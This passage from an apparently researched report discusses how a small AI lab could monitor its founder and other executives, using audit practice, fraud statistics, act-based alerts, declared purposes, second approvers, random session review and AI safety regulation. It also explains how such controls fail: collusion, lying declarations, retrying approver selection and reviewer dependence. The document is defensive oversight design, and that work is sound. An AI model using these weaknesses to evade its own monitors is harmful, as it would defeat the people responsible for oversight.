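Some of this depends on knowing what activity is normal, since one warning sign is an entry by someone who does not usually make entries. But auditors must examine some entries even without a suspicious score and even when the company's controls seem to work, and they must not assume that managers are either honest or dishonest. A lab that adopted the same principle could review its founder's activity routinely, without accusing anyone.

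The PCAOB standard also addresses the problem of authority. An auditor who finds fraud by senior management should report it promptly and directly to the audit committee, a group of board members. The auditor can also count cash or inventory without warning, so that managers have no time to prepare.

Audits have limits that would also apply to a lab. Auditors aim for a high level of assurance, not certainty, and are concerned only with misstatements large enough to matter to the accounts. They rarely authenticate documents, and people who collude can give them false evidence or the same misleading explanation. Some auditors also do the work badly, and PCAOB staff have published guidance on common deficiencies in how they test entries.

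### What fraud cases show about owners and executives

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) collects cases from the investigators who worked on them. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases that investigators examined between January 2024 and September 2025:

| Position of the main culprit | Share of cases | Median loss | Median time before detection | Employer dismissed the culprit | Employer imposed no punishment |
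|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 41% | $50,000 | 8 months | 75% | 2% |
| Manager | 41% | $125,000 | 14 months | 68% | 2% |
| Owner or executive | 16% | $475,000 | 23 months | 52% | 12% |

Owners and executives caused a median loss more than nine times that of employees, and their fraud went undetected for almost three times as long. Part of the difference in losses must come from their access to larger sums. The difference in punishment is harder to explain without their authority, since someone had already discovered the fraud in every case.

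The evidence for override in particular is weaker. Investigators named it as the main weakness in about a fifth of cases at every level. Executives' cases stood out instead for a "poor tone at the top", which investigators blamed in another fifth of them. The figures cover theft, bribery and false accounts, not misuse of AI models, and they leave out undetected fraud.

About half of the cases involved two or more people. The median loss was $55,000 for one culprit, $125,000 for two and $324,000 for three or more. About half of the accomplices were fellow employees, and the rest were mostly vendors and customers. These figures are a reason to avoid relying on any control that assumes people rarely collude.

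Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as the next most common method, and more than half of the tips came from employees. A small lab would therefore do well to give staff a way to report a founder to someone outside the company. Only 24% of the organizations with fewer than 100 employees had a hotline, compared with 85% of larger ones, and 16% conducted surprise audits, compared with 52% of larger ones.

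Surprise audits do not need a baseline. Organizations that used them had a median loss 50% lower than organizations that did not. The difference was 53% for proactive data monitoring, the category closest to behavior analytics. Organizations that use either control probably have other good controls too, so neither figure measures the effect of that control alone. The figures still suggest that a company unable to build a baseline has useful options.

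### Rules triggered by specified acts

An act-based rule raises an alert whenever anyone performs a specified act. The example lab might set alerts for copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of secure storage, opening a colleague's mailbox, or deleting backups. The rule applies equally to the founder and the newest engineer, and it doesn't require knowing what a founder normally does.

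The lab has to decide in advance what matters, so these rules suit a short list of very harmful acts. They cannot catch a chief scientist who reads 40 documents in a day, five of them on behalf of a competitor, because reading a document cannot be on the list.

The rules would raise few alerts for most people. A founder, for example, has little reason to copy model weights. The infrastructure lead would trigger many more. Suppose the rules cover changes to permissions, restored backups and copies of whole directories, and the infrastructure lead does 12 of these on an ordinary day. At fifteen minutes each, the alerts would take three hours of a reviewer's time and use 60% of the lab's budget of 20 alerts. After a few weeks, reviewers would probably start approving them unread or exempt the infrastructure lead altogether, and the rules would no longer be a check on the person most able to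 do the things they cover.

Matching alerts to tickets, the short written requests that many technical teams use to record each job, reduces the reviewer's load. Software can close an alert when a ticket names the same system and action for the same day. If 11 of the 12 alerts match, the reviewer spends fifteen minutes a day instead of three hours. This works only if somebody else writes the tickets, because otherwise the infrastructure lead could write one to cover a theft. An engineer could sign a weekly list of the work that the infrastructure lead plans alone.

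The lab can also write a rule to cover the founder's authority over monitoring. The rule would alert a director whom the founder did not choose whenever someone switches off the logging, exempts an account or edits the monitoring rules. Such changes might happen only a few times a year, so reviewing the alerts would take little time. The founder could still order a change, but the director would know about it.

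### A purpose declared beforehand

The lab can ask people to state a purpose before they open a sensitive system, then compare the logs with it afterward. The stated purpose serves as a baseline for that session. Suppose a founder plans to spend an hour with the financial forecast and the latest safety tests to prepare for a board meeting. If the log shows only those files, the reviewer has nothing to do. If it shows the founder copying model weights, the reviewer can ask why, even if no one else at the lab attends board meetings.

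The declaration has to name systems and a period of time, because "company business" would cover everything a founder might do. When an AI agent does the work, its user's recorded instructions can serve as the declaration.

Suppose the founder, the chief scientist and the infrastructure lead each have 10 sensitive sessions a day. If declaring the plan for a session takes two minutes, each of them spends 20 minutes a day on declarations. Honest work often strays from the plan. If a tenth of the 30 sessions stray, a reviewer has three to look into, which takes about 45 minutes.

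The weakness is that people can lie. A founder who wants to take a technical report to a private venture could declare an investor meeting and open only the files that such a meeting would need, so the log would match the declaration. But the declaration is on record, and an investigator can test it later by looking for the meeting in the calendar or asking the investor. Under the PCAOB standard, auditors similarly check whether documents and other evidence agree with managers' explanations of unusual transactions.

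Some honest purposes are secret, such as a plan to buy another company. In that case, the founder could send the declaration to a director or an outside lawyer, who would open it only if a question arose.

### A second approver

Requiring a second person's approval is the only one of these checks that can stop an act before it happens. Delaney and colleagues call this multi-party authorization and list it among the safeguards a developer's risk report should cover.

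Requiring a second person's approval is most useful for rare and very harmful acts, such as copying model weights. If the lab does this twice a month and each approval takes an hour to arrive, it spends two hours a month waiting. Requiring approval for all 12 of the infrastructure lead's daily acts would interrupt an engineer 3,000 times a year. One-of-a-kind roles are also a problem for this check, because the approver may not understand the request. An engineer who shares the on-call work can judge some of the infrastructure lead's changes but would have to trust the lead's explanation of the others. The rule also needs an exception for emergencies. During an outage at three in the morning, the infrastructure lead could act first, provided that somebody always reviews the act the next day.

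How the approver is chosen matters as much as requiring approval. Suppose two of the lab's 15 engineers would agree to an improper request. If the requester chooses the approver, the request succeeds every time. If software picks one of the 15 at random, it succeeds 2 times in 15, or 13% of the time, and three improper requests in a row succeed about 0.2% of the time. This protection fails if the requester can cancel and try again until the software picks a willing engineer, so a refusal must be final and recorded.

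The calculation is less reassuring for a founder, because all 15 engineers depend on the founder for their jobs and more than two might agree. The most serious actions therefore need approval from someone outside the staff. A director may take half a day to answer, which is workable for requests made twice a month but not for those made 12 times a day.

### Random review by someone independent

The lab can also pick sessions at random and have someone examine them closely. Because chance makes the selection, a person's job has no effect on how often each session comes up. The chance of catching at least one improper session is:

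chance = 1 − (1 − r)ᵏ

Here r is the share of sessions that the lab reviews and k is the number of improper ones. If the lab reviews 5% of sessions, each improper session has a 95% chance of escaping. Twenty improper sessions all escape with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the lab finds at least one of them 64% of the time. The table shows how this changes:

| Improper sessions | Lab reviews 5% | Lab reviews 10% | Lab reviews 20% |
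|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| 5 | 23% | 41% | 67% |
| 20 | 64% | 88% | 99% |
| 45 | 90% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

The result depends on how many sessions are improper, not on how strange they look or whether the person had 200 sessions that year or 20,000. A chief scientist who has leaked documents steadily since joining, so that the leaks look normal for them, is as likely to come up as one who has just started leaking and has the same number of improper sessions.

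Random review is poor at catching a single act. If a lab reviews 5% of sessions at random, a founder who copies everything in one session has a 95% chance of escaping review. The lab should therefore use approvals and rules triggered by specific acts for thefts that take one session, and random review for misuse that goes on for months.

The formula also holds only if the reviewer recognizes every improper session they review. If they recognize only half, the 64% falls to 40%. A founder's sessions are hard both to score and to review because few people know what a founder should be doing. But the reviewer has advantages over the software, such as knowing the declared purpose, reading the files and being able to ask questions.

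With 30 sensitive sessions a day among the three leaders, reviewing 5% means checking about 375 a year. At an hour each, that would take an outsider 375 hours, about a fifth of a full-time job. Reviewing 10% doubles the hours and raises the chance of finding at least one of 20 improper sessions from 64% to 88%. Almost all of the extra time goes to legitimate sessions. Investigating false alarms also takes time on legitimate sessions, but here the lab sets the number of reviews in advance and never has to raise a threshold to keep it down.

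Sampling sessions for review fails if the founder can influence which ones are selected. The reviewer needs a complete list of sessions, has to draw the sample after the sessions have ended, and should answer to somebody other than the founder. If the reviewer is an outside firm, the board should hire it, because a firm whose contract the founder can cancel is no more independent than an employee. Many small companies have no board committee suited to this. ACFE found that 26% of fraud victims with fewer than 100 employees had an independent audit committee, compared with 81% of larger ones.

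### Published rules on executives' logs

Rules on advanced AI now cover insiders, but they do not treat leaders separately. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarizes the two main sets of rules for staff at AI companies. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights from people inside and outside the company, and to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to set a security goal that covers insider threats. None of the provisions in the summary deals with executives' logs.

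SB 53 could still help a lab that wanted to bind its own founder. A large developer has to follow the safety framework it publishes and can be fined up to $1 million per violation. If the framework promised to log every leader's use of unrestricted models and send the logs to an outside reviewer, the founder could not ignore that promise without exposing the lab to a possible fine. But no rule requires a lab to make the promise. Delaney and colleagues point out that SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act require companies to describe their precautions and carry them out, but set no minimum standard for them.

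The law also protects some of the people who might report a founder. According to Kodama and Chen, California employees responsible for assessing or managing risk may take evidence of a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general or federal authorities, and their employer may not retaliate.

A 60-person lab may be exempt from much of this, because SB 53's stricter requirements apply only to developers that have used at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. A new lab with a large model and no customers would not meet the revenue test.

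The most detailed guidance on what to report is a guide that Delaney and colleagues published in April 2026. It defines insiders as employees or contractors with privileged access, which would normally include a founder who works at the company. It recommends reporting how many people have each level of access, how many can use models with reduced safeguards, and how the company identifies and reviews people whose behavior raises concern. It does not cover whether any leader's account is exempt from logging, or whether the people who review leaders' logs work for those leaders. A developer could add both in a few lines, but the public would probably not see them, because the guide recommends sending information about insiders to regulators in a confidential annex so that a malicious employee cannot learn how the defenses work.

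The guide quotes Anthropic's admission that it could not yet defend against sophisticated insiders. It also quotes OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in which the company wrote that safeguards have to withstand malicious people inside the company as well as outside it. Neither company distinguished executives from other staff in these statements, so an outsider cannot tell from them whether either lab logs its leaders' sessions in the same way as everyone else's, or who would review them.
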